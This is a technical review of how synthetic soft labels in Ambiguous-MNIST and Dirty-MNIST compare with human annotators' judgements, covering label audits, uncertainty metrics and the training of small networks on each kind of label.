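The human and model labels both average 0.72 for 4 and 0.28 for 9, with a mean entropy of 0.54 nats, so the model passes the aggregate test. It also passes the top-class test, because 4 leads on every image. But the rank correlation between the human and model entropies is −1, the worst possible score, and the total variation distance is 0.35 on both A and C. Someone using the model's labels to choose one digit for a second opinion would pick C, which nine in ten people read the same way, over A, which divides people almost evenly.

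Giving all three digits the same label of 0.72/0.28 would match the human labels more closely than the reversed labels do, with an average KL divergence of 0.05 nats instead of 0.23. This constant label would also be perfectly calibrated to people's votes, since 72% of all votes are for 4, but it would not distinguish A from C.

The aggregate test is easy to pass because it involves only a few numbers, which a designer can often match by adjusting one setting, such as temperature. With two classes, changing the temperature never alters which of two images has the higher entropy, so it could correct a dataset's average entropy while leaving a rank correlation of −1 unchanged.

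A model's average KL divergence from human votes can improve without the model getting any better at ranking items by uncertainty. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a language model on ChaosNLI sentence pairs with different amounts of label smoothing. Smoothing cut the average divergence from 0.226 to as little as 0.175, about halfway to the 0.136 of a model trained on the votes themselves. The correlation between model and human entropy was 0.49 without smoothing and between 0.45 and 0.49 with it, whereas training on the votes raised it to 0.64. Smoothing added a little uncertainty to every label, which brought the model's predictions closer to the human votes on average but didn't help it identify which items were uncertain.

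Only passing the distribution test guarantees passing the other three. A model can pass the ranking test and fail the top-class test. For example, swapping 4 and 9 in a perfect set of labels makes every top class wrong without changing any entropy. Passing the aggregate test guarantees none of the others. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) produced an extreme case with real votes by shuffling the CIFAR-10H soft labels among the images. The overall amount of disagreement stayed the same, but a network trained on the shuffled labels was right only 12% of the time, and its entropy was uncorrelated with people's.

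### Why a classifier's probabilities can differ from people's answers

The two differ mainly because a classifier learns to predict which digit the writer meant, while a human soft label records how readers classify the image. Suppose 100 training digits look almost exactly alike, 80 written by people who meant a 4 and 20 by people who meant a 9. Training minimises the average loss, which for this shape is lowest when the classifier gives 4 a probability of 0.8, the share of these digits labelled 4. If 100 readers saw the shape, most would choose whichever digit seemed likelier, so perhaps 95 would say 4, and the human soft label would be 0.95. Better training would not close this gap, because 0.8 is already the correct probability that the writer meant a 4.

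Reducing readers' labels to a majority vote causes a related problem. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows mathematically that a classifier trained on majority labels learns, roughly, how likely a majority is to choose each class. If 60% of readers see a 4, the chance of a majority for 4 is 68% in a panel of five and about 93% in a panel of 51. In the paper's simplest case, where all readers follow the same rule, the classifier's raw scores grow roughly with the square root of the number of readers. Quadrupling the panel would then double the scores, which could turn a probability of 0.73 into 0.88. A larger panel makes the top class more reliable but moves the classifier's probabilities further from the share of readers who choose each class.

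Many datasets also leave out the images that divide people. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one, and ImageNet included a picture only if several crowdworkers agreed. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, models this as a rule that an image enters the dataset only if all its labellers agree. With three labellers, a picture that 60% of people call a cat and 40% a dog has a 28% chance (0.6³ + 0.4³) of getting in, and if it does, its label is "cat" 77% of the time. A picture that divides people 90/10 gets in 73% of the time and then almost always carries the majority label. The classifier is therefore trained on few ambiguous images, and their labels understate how much people disagree.

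Aitchison's evidence for this account is indirect. Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible versions of a network, usually do better on such benchmarks when their uncertainty is artificially reduced. That would make sense if the labels were more certain than a single person's judgement. When Aitchison trained on the CIFAR-10H votes instead of the single labels, the benefit almost disappeared. Some of it remained in a set of galaxy pictures that nobody had filtered for agreement, so curation is probably not the whole explanation.

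Generated images pose a further problem because they may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Training constrains a network's output only where there are examples. Mukhoti and colleagues show that elsewhere, the entropy for the same image can range from low to high across networks trained on the same data. They also point out that ambiguity in the data is undefined for an image that could never occur there, because calculating the probability of a label given the image requires dividing by the probability of the image, which is zero. The mutual-information filter in Ambiguous-MNIST catches many but not all such images.

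Researchers can find images that people and models classify differently if they search for them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), two people agreed on such images 81.3% of the time on average, while a person and a model agreed 67.3% of the time. This is a deliberately hard case, and ordinary generators don't aim for disagreement. Still, it shows that models and people can disagree on images that people don't find confusing.

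Choosing images by a model's entropy selects the ones that are hard for the model. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* examined the 300 highest-entropy images among the 10,000 in MNIST's test set and judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. Some of the rest were unreadable, and others were clear digits that the classifier was unsure about. The three authors judged the images by eye, so another panel might have counted 10 or 40, but hardly 300. The check also could not find digits that people disagree about but the classifier labels confidently, because those would not have been among the 300.

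Labels taken from a blending ratio fail for a different reason, which is that human judgements do not change in proportion to the ratio. Measured responses to blends follow an S-shaped curve, and a digit made of 70% of one image and 30% of another might look like the first to nearly everyone. If 92% of people see a 4 at a ratio of 0.7, the mixup label overstates their doubt. Near the point where most people switch from one digit to the other, a small change in the ratio can move many votes, but the label changes only slightly. Such labels could still do well on the ranking test if the switch comes at about the same ratio for every pair of images. If one digit of a pair dominates the blend, the order will be wrong too.

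### Could a model learn how people divide?

These problems come from how people have built datasets and labels, and a different procedure could avoid them. The simplest alternative is to train a model on many people's votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct thing to learn. The usual loss then has the right target. Writing h for the human soft label and m for the model's, it splits into two parts:

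−Σ hᵢ ln mᵢ = H(h) + KL(human ‖ model)

The first part is the entropy of the human label, which the model cannot affect. The second is zero only when the model reproduces the human distribution. With enough votes and a flexible enough model, the output therefore estimates how people's votes split. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, showing that training on all the individual votes recovers the true probabilities if the model correctly describes how labellers answer.

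Hard labels drawn at random from the votes have the same effect on average as soft labels, as with the ten labels per image in Ambiguous-MNIST. The problem with MNIST's labels is therefore that they come from the people who wrote the digits. Soft labels recording what several writers meant by each shape would have the same problem. In practice, it helps to redraw the labels frequently. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 50 passes through the data instead of one, the loss against the human votes rose from 0.50 to 0.67, probably because the network began to memorise individual votes.

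An analyst can also lose the distribution when combining many votes. Suppose 60 of 100 people read a digit as a 4 and 40 as a 9. If the analyst assumes that there is one true answer and that each person finds it 60% of the time, they should conclude that 4 is correct with 99.97% probability. With six votes against four, the same reasoning gives 69%. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) reports this drift towards certainty as votes accumulate, and finds that a method which assumes an underlying distribution recovers the probabilities well. With only three votes per item, though, the method that assumed a single answer did better.

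The best evidence that a model can learn the distribution of human answers at scale comes from Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers answer questions about the shapes of galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) aims to predict the response of a typical volunteer. It assumes that a fixed fraction of all possible volunteers would give each answer, and treats the recorded votes as random draws from that population.

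Walmsley, Géron and colleagues (2023), in *Galaxy Zoo DESI*, trained models in this way on about 10 million volunteer classifications of 401,000 galaxies, then applied them to 8.7 million galaxies. The models typically predicted the share of volunteers choosing an answer to within 5–10%. Collecting 40 classifications for each galaxy would have taken the volunteers about 200 years.

A typical error of that size could still hide larger errors on the galaxies people disagree about, because it averages over easy ones too. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) tested a later model on more than 41,000 galaxies and found it most accurate where volunteers nearly all agreed and less reliable on the more subjective answers. However, leaving out the galaxies with uncertain labels made only a small difference. The model seems to have learned most of the distribution of human answers but to be weakest where volunteers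 disagree, which is the part that matters most for judging ambiguous images.

The guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions about how labellers answer. Cheng and colleagues find that if these are wrong, training on all the votes leaves an error in the model's choice of class that adding labellers does not remove. Training on majority labels is then the safer way to find the top class, although the resulting probabilities are still overconfident. New images must also resemble those that people voted on, and images from a generator built to produce unusual digits may not.

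### When are human votes the right standard?

All four tests take people's answers as the standard, which suits some uses of a label better than others. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 for an image of a digit, that number could be the chance that "4" is correct or the share of people who would say "4". In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use both readings, often without saying which. Baan and colleagues want models to provide both kinds of information but doubt that one set of probabilities can do so, since an even split might mean that two answers are plausible or that the model's prediction is worthless. They would use the probabilities to represent how people's answers divide, and estimate the risk of error separately.

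A post office needs the first reading, because the correct digit in a postcode is the one the writer meant. For the shape that 80 of 100 writers meant as a 4, a classifier's 0.8 is therefore more useful than the readers' 0.95. A poor score on the distribution test would not show a fault in that classifier.

The same goes for any task with a true answer that viewers can miss. An animal photographed at night belongs to one species, whatever volunteers label it. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) therefore trains models on volunteers' labels but tests them on images that experts have classified. Disagreement among the volunteers is a sign that a photograph is difficult, but a model that reproduced their votes perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Walmsley and colleagues give a similar warning about galaxies. Their models reliably predict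 what volunteers will see in a picture, but the fainter and more distant the galaxy, the less the picture shows of how it would look from closer by. Some datasets mix the two standards. In a collection of skin-lesion images that Cheng and colleagues describe, laboratory tests confirm the malignant cases, while agreement among physicians decides the benign ones.

A project can also decide whether an image has a true answer. For example, it might instruct its annotators to label any digit with an open top as a 4. An annotator who then answers 9 has broken the rule, and the disagreement is weak evidence about how the digit looks. Without the rule, 9 is a legitimate reading.

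Even where people's answers are the right standard, they depend on the question. Between campaigns, Galaxy Zoo replaced a yes-or-no question about whether a galaxy has a central bar with a choice of "strong", "weak" or "no". It also revised its icons, tutorial and field guide explicitly to shift volunteers' answers, and the volunteers themselves may have changed over seven years. Walmsley and colleagues therefore trained their models to predict each campaign's answers separately. This approach seems right for digits too, because a human soft label describes particular people answering a particular question.

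An average can also misrepresent everyone in it. If all the readers in one country saw a 1 and all those in another saw a 7, the pooled label of 0.5/0.5 would describe none of them. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited annotators in France, Germany and the United States partly because handwriting differs between those countries. They found no notable regional differences, so this may be a small problem for digits. Careless answers are harder to deal with, because when several readings are plausible, nobody can say for certain which minority votes were mistakes. These are good reasons to report who answered, what they saw on the screen and how much a second group would differ from the first, but they don't make a model's probabilities a better record of how people divide, because those probabilities also depend on hidden choices.

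The case for human votes is strongest for generated images. Nobody wrote the digits in Ambiguous-MNIST, so there is no intended digit for a classifier to estimate or an expert to discover. The images were generated to look ambiguous to viewers, and only viewers' judgements can show whether they do.

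## What did people see when they relabelled a synthetic digit dataset?

Pavlovic and colleagues showed people 2,484 images from Ambiguous-MNIST and 3,045 handwritten digits from MNIST, then compared their answers with the existing labels. They call this an audit, which checks a dataset's labels against new human judgements and its images for duplicates. The MNIST digits act as a control. If careless annotators or confusing questions caused most of the label changes, the new labels would differ from the old ones on both datasets.

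### How the team chose the images

The team started with four digit datasets. It dropped ARDIS, a collection of 7,474 historical Swedish digits, because the collection is small and a simple network learned all of it easily. It also dropped the AmbiGuess digits, most of which looked like half of one digit's pixels laid over half of another's. That left MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST.

A random sample of MNIST would consist almost entirely of obvious digits, so the team selected images using dataset cartography, which maps each training image by a network's average confidence in the image's label during training and by how much that confidence varies. For Ambiguous-MNIST, the team trained a small network for 20 passes through the data. Images counted as easy if their average confidence was above 0.7 and the standard deviation was below 0.1, and as hard if the average was below 0.3 and the standard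 deviation was below 0.1. Images with an average between 0.3 and 0.7 and a higher standard deviation counted as ambiguous. For MNIST, the team used 5 passes and a standard deviation cut-off of 0.125. These categories describe how well a network learns the existing labels, so people may still disagree about an "easy" image.

Pavlovic and colleagues describe the sample as balanced across the range of difficulty, but they also required at least 150 easy images of each digit in the training portion so that a network could learn from it. At least 1,500 of the 1,738 training images for Ambiguous-MNIST, or 86%, were therefore easy. For MNIST the minimum is 70%. Difficult images are thus a minority in both datasets, although the sample contains more of them than a random draw from MNIST would.

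### What the annotators did

For each image, annotators answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9. The instructions gave no examples of a properly labelled uncertain image, because examples could have steered the answers. The annotators came from the crowdsourcing site Prolific and had approval rates of at least 99% on earlier tasks. Three obvious digits served as attention checks, and the team excluded anyone who got one wrong. Each image had three to ten annotators, about six on average, and 22% had five or fewer.

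The number of participants is not entirely clear. The main text gives 480 annotators with about 70 images each, while the appendix gives 160 from three countries. The counts of annotators per image add up to 33,594 judgements, which is 70 each for 480 people or 210 each for 160. The median session lasted 14.6 minutes, which allows about 12 seconds per image for 70 images but only 4 seconds for 210, very little time for ten questions. So 480 is more plausible, and 160 could be the number per country, although the paper does not confirm this. At the reported rate of £15.65 an hour, 480 sessions would have cost roughly £1,800 before fees.

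Response times suggest that the "unsure" answers reflect real hesitation. Annotators took longer on images that more of them were unsure about, with a rank correlation of 0.49 on Ambiguous-MNIST and 0.40 on MNIST, and careless clicking would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### From answers to labels

The team turned the answers into two human soft labels, which differ only in whether "unsure" counts as much as "yes" or half as much. In this invented example, six people look at the 4-or-9 digit and say no to every digit not listed in the table.

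| Annotator | Answers | Label with equal weights | Label with half weight for "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes to 4 | 4: 1 | 4: 1 |
| 4 | Yes to 4, unsure about 9 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 | 4: 0.67, 9: 0.33 |
| 5 | Unsure about 4 and 9 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 |
| 6 | Yes to 9 | 9: 1 | 9: 1 |
| Average of all six | | 4: 0.67, 9: 0.33 | 4: 0.69, 9: 0.31 |

The team also calculated two uncertainty scores. The unsure proportion is the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once, here two out of six, or 0.33. The mean uncertainty is the number of "unsure" answers an annotator gave divided by the number of possible labels (11, counting "not a digit"), averaged over all annotators. Annotator 4 contributes 1/11 and annotator 5 contributes 2/11, so the average over all six is 0.045.

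Annotator 6 disagrees with most of the others but reports no doubt, so they affect the soft label without adding to either uncertainty score. But disagreement and stated doubt usually occur together. The rank correlation between the entropy of the soft label and the unsure proportion was 0.76 on both datasets.

The weight given to "unsure" hardly matters. The entropies of the two versions of the soft label had a rank correlation of at least 0.996 on both datasets. This is probably because annotators who were unsure at all gave that answer for about two digits per image on average, and two "unsure" answers split the probability evenly under either weighting. The half weight makes a difference only when someone combines "yes" and "unsure", as annotator 4 does.

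### How the old and new labels compare

| Measure | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Images with some variation between annotators | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| Images whose top class changed | 3.4% | 33.2% |
| Cohen's kappa between old and new labels | 0.957 | 0.630 |
| Average share of annotators who were unsure | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| Images labelled "not a digit" | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The Ambiguous-MNIST images largely work as intended. People recognised nearly all of them as digits, and were unsure about them three times as often as they were about a set of MNIST digits that included unusually difficult ones. The labels work much less well. On about 825 of the 2,484 images, the digit people chose most often was different from the one the classifiers rated most likely.

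As with the CIFAR-10H votes, a single slip can make an image count as varied, even if only one of the six annotators marks one extra digit as "unsure". If each annotator independently had the same chance of departing from the others, that chance would have to be 8% to produce all the variation on MNIST and 24% on Ambiguous-MNIST. Accidental clicks could explain much of the MNIST figure but are unlikely to explain the Ambiguous-MNIST one, because the annotators answered the same questions for both datasets.

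Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If all ten digits are equally common, chance agreement is 10%, and the 66.8% of labels that stayed the same give

κ = (0.668 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.63

The kappa is therefore the same finding as the 33% on another scale, and doesn't strengthen it.

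Pavlovic and colleagues also measured how well the annotators agreed with one another. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that allows for many annotators, and found 0.835 on Ambiguous-MNIST and 0.973 on MNIST. If the digits are equally common, an alpha of 0.835 means that two people picked the same digit about 85% of the time. The annotators' joint choice matched the synthetic label on only 67% of images. Comparing these two percentages is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because the alpha excludes every answer in which someone accepted more than one digit, and those answers come mostly from the hardest images. The results still suggest that people agree with one another more than with the synthetic labels.

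### Could the method explain the changes?

The share of labels that would change across the whole of Ambiguous-MNIST is probably below 33%, because the sample likely includes too many hard images. These are images whose labels a network repeatedly failed to reproduce, so their labels are especially likely to be wrong. But images outside the easy group can't account for all the changes. They make up at most 14% of the sample, assuming the other portions have the same mix as the training portion, as the team intended. Even if all of their labels changed, at least 22% of the easy images' labels must have changed too. By the same reasoning, at least 77% of the easy images showed some variation between annotators.

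Near-ties are a more serious problem. A synthetic label of 0.52/0.48 and a human label of 0.48/0.52 are almost identical, yet their top classes differ. Small panels add to the problem. Suppose a synthetic label of 0.6/0.4 exactly matches how people would divide. If six people cast one vote each, the less popular digit will come out on top about 32% of the time, counting half of the ties. For a label of 0.9/0.1, this happens less than 1% of the time.

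Perfect labels could therefore produce the 33% figure by chance, but only if the typical label in the sample were about as even as 0.6/0.4. That seems unlikely, because 43% of the labels in the full test set are roughly 0.9/0.1 or more lopsided. Near-ties probably explain many of the changes but leave many others unexplained. Breaking down the changes by how even the synthetic label was would settle this better than any single percentage.

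When all the annotators agreed on an image, a near-tie among people can't explain why its label changed. Pavlovic and colleagues suggest that most of these images needed a new top class. This is probably an overstatement, since a LeNet trained on the synthetic labels still agreed with the annotators on 78% of the unanimous test images. But replacing the synthetic labels with the annotators' majority choices raised accuracy on these images by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the network, so at least some digits that were clear to people must have had the wrong synthetic label.

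The share, whatever its exact value, applies to one dataset. Pavlovic and colleagues say that their findings depend on the method that produced its labels and that more advanced methods might come closer to human uncertainty. The comparison of top classes also doesn't show whether the synthetic labels rank the images correctly by uncertainty, which the audit examines through the behaviour of trained networks.

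### Duplicates and leakage

The 1,392 exact duplicates make up 11.6% of Ambiguous-MNIST. If copies of an image appear in both the training and test sets, a network can do well on the test copy by memorising the training copy.

The paper doesn't give the number of test images that have an exact copy in the training set, but it is at most 1,392, or 23% of the 6,000 test images. Leakage should be most common among the images with the most uncertain labels, because of the way the sampling code repeats images, and those are the images that matter most in a test of uncertainty.

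Pavlovic and colleagues found this leakage in three of their four candidate datasets, all except MNIST. They removed 126 duplicates from ARDIS and considered only the training images of AmbiGuess because its test set overlapped with them. They searched only for exact copies, so images that differ by a few pixels could remain in any of the four.

### What is at stake for Dirty-MNIST

Errors in Ambiguous-MNIST also affect Dirty-MNIST, a benchmark that Mukhoti and colleagues made from equal parts Ambiguous-MNIST and MNIST. Researchers use it to test whether a network can tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing that the network never sees in training.

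Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, call Dirty-MNIST the "primary community standard" for testing both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. They used it to check whether these networks still give good uncertainty estimates when their numbers are stored with only 4 bits. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) uses it to test a faster way of running these networks. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to test networks for small devices, and describes the Ambiguous-MNIST images as "inherently ambiguous". Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, chose the benchmark partly because it "provides gold labels for boundary classes", meaning images that lie between two digits.

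Borras and colleagues score aleatoric uncertainty by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Ambiguous-MNIST image a higher entropy than a randomly chosen MNIST image. Guessing scores 0.5, and separating the two datasets perfectly scores 1. The measure treats every Ambiguous-MNIST image as ambiguous and every MNIST image as clear.

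A model that gave a high score to every audited image on which people disagreed, and a low score to the rest, would flag 80.5% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images and 39.6% of the MNIST ones. Its AUROC for separating the two datasets would be only 0.70. The audited MNIST digits are harder than average, but even if nobody disagreed about any MNIST digit, the model would reach only 0.90. A score with more than two levels could do better, but a network that gets close to 1 is probably separating the datasets more sharply than people's judgements would justify.

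A network could get a high AUROC by recognising where an image came from. People wrote the MNIST digits, whereas a decoder network produced the others, and the two may differ in ways unrelated to ambiguity, such as the sharpness of the strokes. The networks train on both datasets and could learn that decoder-made images tend to have inconsistent labels. A network that gave the same high entropy to every such image would get a perfect AUROC without distinguishing clear generated digits from ambiguous ones.

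Some conclusions from Dirty-MNIST do not depend on human judgement. Borras and colleagues mainly ask whether a compressed network keeps the original's uncertainty estimates, and both networks use the same images and labels. Mukhoti and colleagues used the dataset to show that entropy alone cannot separate images with several possible labels from unfamiliar ones. Their argument requires labels that would remain unpredictable even with more data. Labels drawn at random from a softmax meet that requirement whether or not people find the digit ambiguous.

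The same applies to a test in which the researchers let a network select its own training images from a pool of 1,000 MNIST images and 60,000 from Ambiguous-MNIST. A network that selected by entropy never got above about 50% accuracy, because it kept picking images with unpredictable labels. The researchers' own method, which looks for unfamiliar images, reached 70% with 240 images. Avoiding the Ambiguous-MNIST images was the right choice even if many of them were clear digits with wrong labels. These results cannot establish that a network is uncertain about the same images as people are.

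Published scores may also be hard to compare, because descriptions of the benchmark differ. Mukhoti and colleagues describe a test set of 20,000 images, half of them from Ambiguous-MNIST. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) describes one of 70,000, with 60,000 from Ambiguous-MNIST, which matches the 6,000 images with ten labels each in the released files. Ambiguous-MNIST therefore counts for 50% of overall accuracy in one version and 86% in the other. The best possible expected accuracy on its images is below 100%, because no network can predict a random draw. For an image with a label of 0.6/0.4, it is 60%.

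### The circularity objection

The benchmark of Borras and colleagues illustrates the earlier objection in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* that Ambiguous-MNIST is circular as a test of uncertainty methods. They measure aleatoric uncertainty by the average entropy of a network's softmax outputs, and epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. The Ambiguous-MNIST images should show raised entropy and near-zero mutual information, but the filters that built the dataset selected images for this pattern. To some extent, then, the benchmark tests whether new networks agree with the five used to select the images.

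Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the networks that labelled the data and trained new ones, which still had high entropy on the ambiguous images regardless of their design. The high entropy is therefore not just a quirk of the five original networks. However, the new networks had learned from the Ambiguous-MNIST labels, so some agreement was to be expected.

A comparison by Weiss and colleagues removes that problem. Networks trained only on ordinary MNIST had an average entropy of 0.68 on Ambiguous-MNIST and 0.11 on ordinary test digits, so even networks that never saw the synthetic labels are less certain about the ambiguous images. But these networks share their training data with the five that did the labelling, so they may make the same mistakes.

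The evidence is weak for the objection's further prediction that circular data will favour softmax-based methods over others. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 supervisors on their own AmbiGuess digits, which no classifier had selected. Softmax entropy still separated ambiguous from ordinary digits with an AUROC of 0.97, while three methods that measure how unusual an image is for the network scored between 0.17 and 0.48. Softmax entropy's advantage over those methods therefore probably doesn't come from circular selection, at least for images that a generator labels as ambiguous.

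Weiss and colleagues' reasoning was also partly circular. They concluded that AmbiGuess digits are more ambiguous than those of Ambiguous-MNIST in part because classifiers had a higher average entropy on them (1.22 against 0.88), which again uses a network's uncertainty as the measure of ambiguity. They left a large human experiment to future work.

The audit's published data include human soft labels and the proportion of unsure responses for each Ambiguous-MNIST image it covers, so researchers can now test whether a network's entropy ranks these generated digits in the same order as people's answers do. A network could not pass this test by recognising which dataset an image came from, because all the images come from the same one.

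## How do models trained on synthetic labels differ from models trained on human ones?

Pavlovic and colleagues trained small neural networks on the relabelled digits, some with the old synthetic labels and others with the new human ones. The networks trained on synthetic labels predicted those labels well but matched people less often than those trained on human labels. When trained on synthetic labels, LeNet, the network with the most detailed results, was also almost as confident about images that divided the annotators as about images they all read the same way.

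The team used three networks: one with a single hidden layer of 128 units, one with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and LeNet. It chose small networks because large ones can memorise whatever labels they receive, which would hide the differences between types of label. It trained each network six times on each type of label, with different random seeds, and averaged the results. The team used 1,738 images from Ambiguous-MNIST for training, 373 for deciding when to stop training and 373 for testing.

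The results are split into unanimous images, on which the annotators agreed, and varied images, on which they differed. The reported percentages imply that the Ambiguous-MNIST test set contains 80 unanimous images and 293 varied ones.

### Why the team also trained on majority labels

Human soft labels can differ from synthetic labels in their top class and in how they spread probability across the classes. If a network improves when trained on human soft labels instead, either difference could be the reason.

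To separate the two, the team also trained networks on the annotators' majority choice as a hard label. The three labels for the 4-or-9 digit might look like this. The human labels come from the earlier example with six annotators, and the synthetic label is invented.

| Training label | Probability of 4 | Probability of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Human majority | 1 | 0 |
| Human soft | 0.69 | 0.31 |

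Replacing the synthetic label with the majority label corrects the top class from 9 to 4. The soft label keeps 4 as the top class and adds the annotators' uncertainty, so any further improvement from using it can't come from correcting wrong labels.

In earlier work, Peterson and colleagues compared networks trained on ordinary hard labels with networks trained directly on the human soft labels in CIFAR-10H. The soft labels cut the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 images, and from 2.9 to 1.8 on a test set much less like the training images. Some of this improvement could have come from images whose original label was wrong.

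Replacing the original MNIST labels with majority labels changes only the top class, because the original labels are hard. The synthetic labels in Ambiguous-MNIST are soft, so replacing them corrects the top class but also removes the synthetic spread, making the two effects harder to separate. Training on a hard version of the synthetic labels would have separated them, but the study did not do this.

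### The accuracy reversal

The ranking of the networks depends on whose labels count as correct. These are LeNet's results on the varied images:

| Trained on | Agreement with synthetic top class | Agreement with human top class |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic labels | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| Human majority labels | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Human soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% |

LeNet's 88.0% shows that the synthetic labels contain regularities that a network can learn. Random guessing would score about 10%, and LeNet could not have memorised these test images because the team had removed exact duplicates. The two simpler networks scored 77% and 80%. Mukhoti and colleagues had taken the labels from other neural networks, trained on MNIST, which probably made them easier to learn. These scores do not measure whether people would agree with the labels, and the drop to 56.3% shows that they often do not.

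That drop combines two kinds of error: the synthetic labels often differ from people's choices, and the network does not reproduce the synthetic labels perfectly. The first can be estimated. The synthetic and human top classes match on 67% of all images and on roughly 80% of the unanimous ones, which make up about a fifth of the dataset, so they must match on about 64% of the varied images. A network that copied every synthetic label would therefore score about 64% against people, almost the same as the 65.1% of the LeNet trained on human soft labels.

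On images that divide people, the existing synthetic labels identify the top class about as well as a small network trained on 1,738 human soft labels. A larger network or more human labels might do better. Any network's score would also be limited, because a panel of six often misses the more popular reading.

On the unanimous images, the LeNet trained on human soft labels agreed with people on 96.5% of images and with the synthetic labels on 80.2%. The synthetic top class must therefore differ from the human one on between 16% and 23% of these images (19.8% plus or minus 3.5%), far fewer than the majority that Pavlovic and colleagues suggest.

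### Do human labels have a home advantage?

A network trained on human labels has an advantage when it is also tested on human labels. On the varied images, the two LeNets did almost equally badly on the kind of labels they weren't trained on. The LeNet trained on synthetic labels had a Brier score of 0.075 against synthetic labels and 0.334 against human ones, where lower is better. The LeNet trained on human soft labels scored 0.157 against human labels and 0.341 against synthetic ones.

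This means the comparison cannot show that human labels produce better networks in general, though that is not a problem if the aim is to find out which network matches people.

The MNIST results offer some evidence that training on human soft labels may improve accuracy on varied images. All three networks did slightly better on these images than when trained on MNIST's original labels, even when the test used the original labels. LeNet's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 73.7%, and the other two networks gained about 2.3 points. However, the MNIST test set has only about 190 varied images, so these differences amount to just two to four images.

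Collins and colleagues provide a better check because they tested networks on labels from a different group of people who had answered a different question. Networks trained on their CIFAR-10S labels had a cross-entropy of 1.37 against CIFAR-10H votes, compared with 1.33 for networks trained on CIFAR-10H itself. Networks trained on CIFAR-10H also did slightly better on the CIFAR-10S labels than networks trained on CIFAR-10S. What a network learns from one group's soft labels seems to carry over to another's, at least on those photographs.

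### How much comes from correcting labels, and how much from uncertainty?

The table shows the change in accuracy against human labels at each step, in percentage points. The ranges cover the three networks.

| Test images | From original or synthetic labels to majority labels | From majority labels to human soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
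| Ambiguous-MNIST, varied | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, varied | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |

Most of the improvement on the unanimous Ambiguous-MNIST images comes from the new top classes. On the varied images, adding uncertainty helps at least as much as changing the top class. Majority labels make almost no difference on MNIST, where few labels changed, and nearly all of the improvement there comes from the soft labels.

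The smaller differences could be due to chance. Pavlovic and colleagues report how much accuracy varies between seeds, but all six runs use the same test images. With only 293 varied images, an accuracy of around 60% has a standard error of nearly 3 points from the choice of images alone. Comparisons between networks are somewhat more reliable because every network is tested on the same images. Soft labels also produce a gain for every network in both datasets.

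Soft labels help on unanimous images even though the soft label there is usually the same as the majority label, so the improvement must come from the other training images. A network trained to treat an ambiguous shape as certainly a 4 may become too inclined to read similar 9s as 4s, and a label of 0.69/0.31 biases it less towards 4. The paper describes this effect as regularisation, meaning that it discourages the network from fitting its training labels too closely.

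Accuracy depends only on the top class, so KL divergence is a better test of the predicted probabilities. LeNet's average divergence from the human soft labels of the varied images was 1.61 nats after training on synthetic labels, 0.91 after training on majority labels and 0.48 after training on human soft labels. At 1.61 nats, the network typically assigned people's answers about 20% of the probability they had in the human soft labels (e⁻¹·⁶¹ ≈ 0.20), compared with about 62% at 0.48 nats.

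The network trained on majority labels came closer to people's judgements than the one trained on synthetic labels, even though only the synthetic labels contain uncertainty. Wrong top classes probably explain much of this, because KL divergence heavily penalises a network that gives little probability to the answer most people chose. Of the total reduction of 1.13 nats, the switch to majority labels accounts for 0.71 and the added uncertainty for 0.43. On MNIST's varied images, the added uncertainty accounts for more of the reduction (0.99, compared with 0.55 for the switch). On the unanimous Ambiguous-MNIST images, LeNet's divergence was already 0.27 with majority labels, and adding uncertainty barely changed it.

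These improvements came from about six annotators per image, far fewer than the 51 used for CIFAR-10H. But they may not depend on *human* uncertainty, because any softening of a hard label can make a network less overconfident. Testing this would require a network trained on majority labels with a fixed amount of label smoothing, which the digit study does not include.

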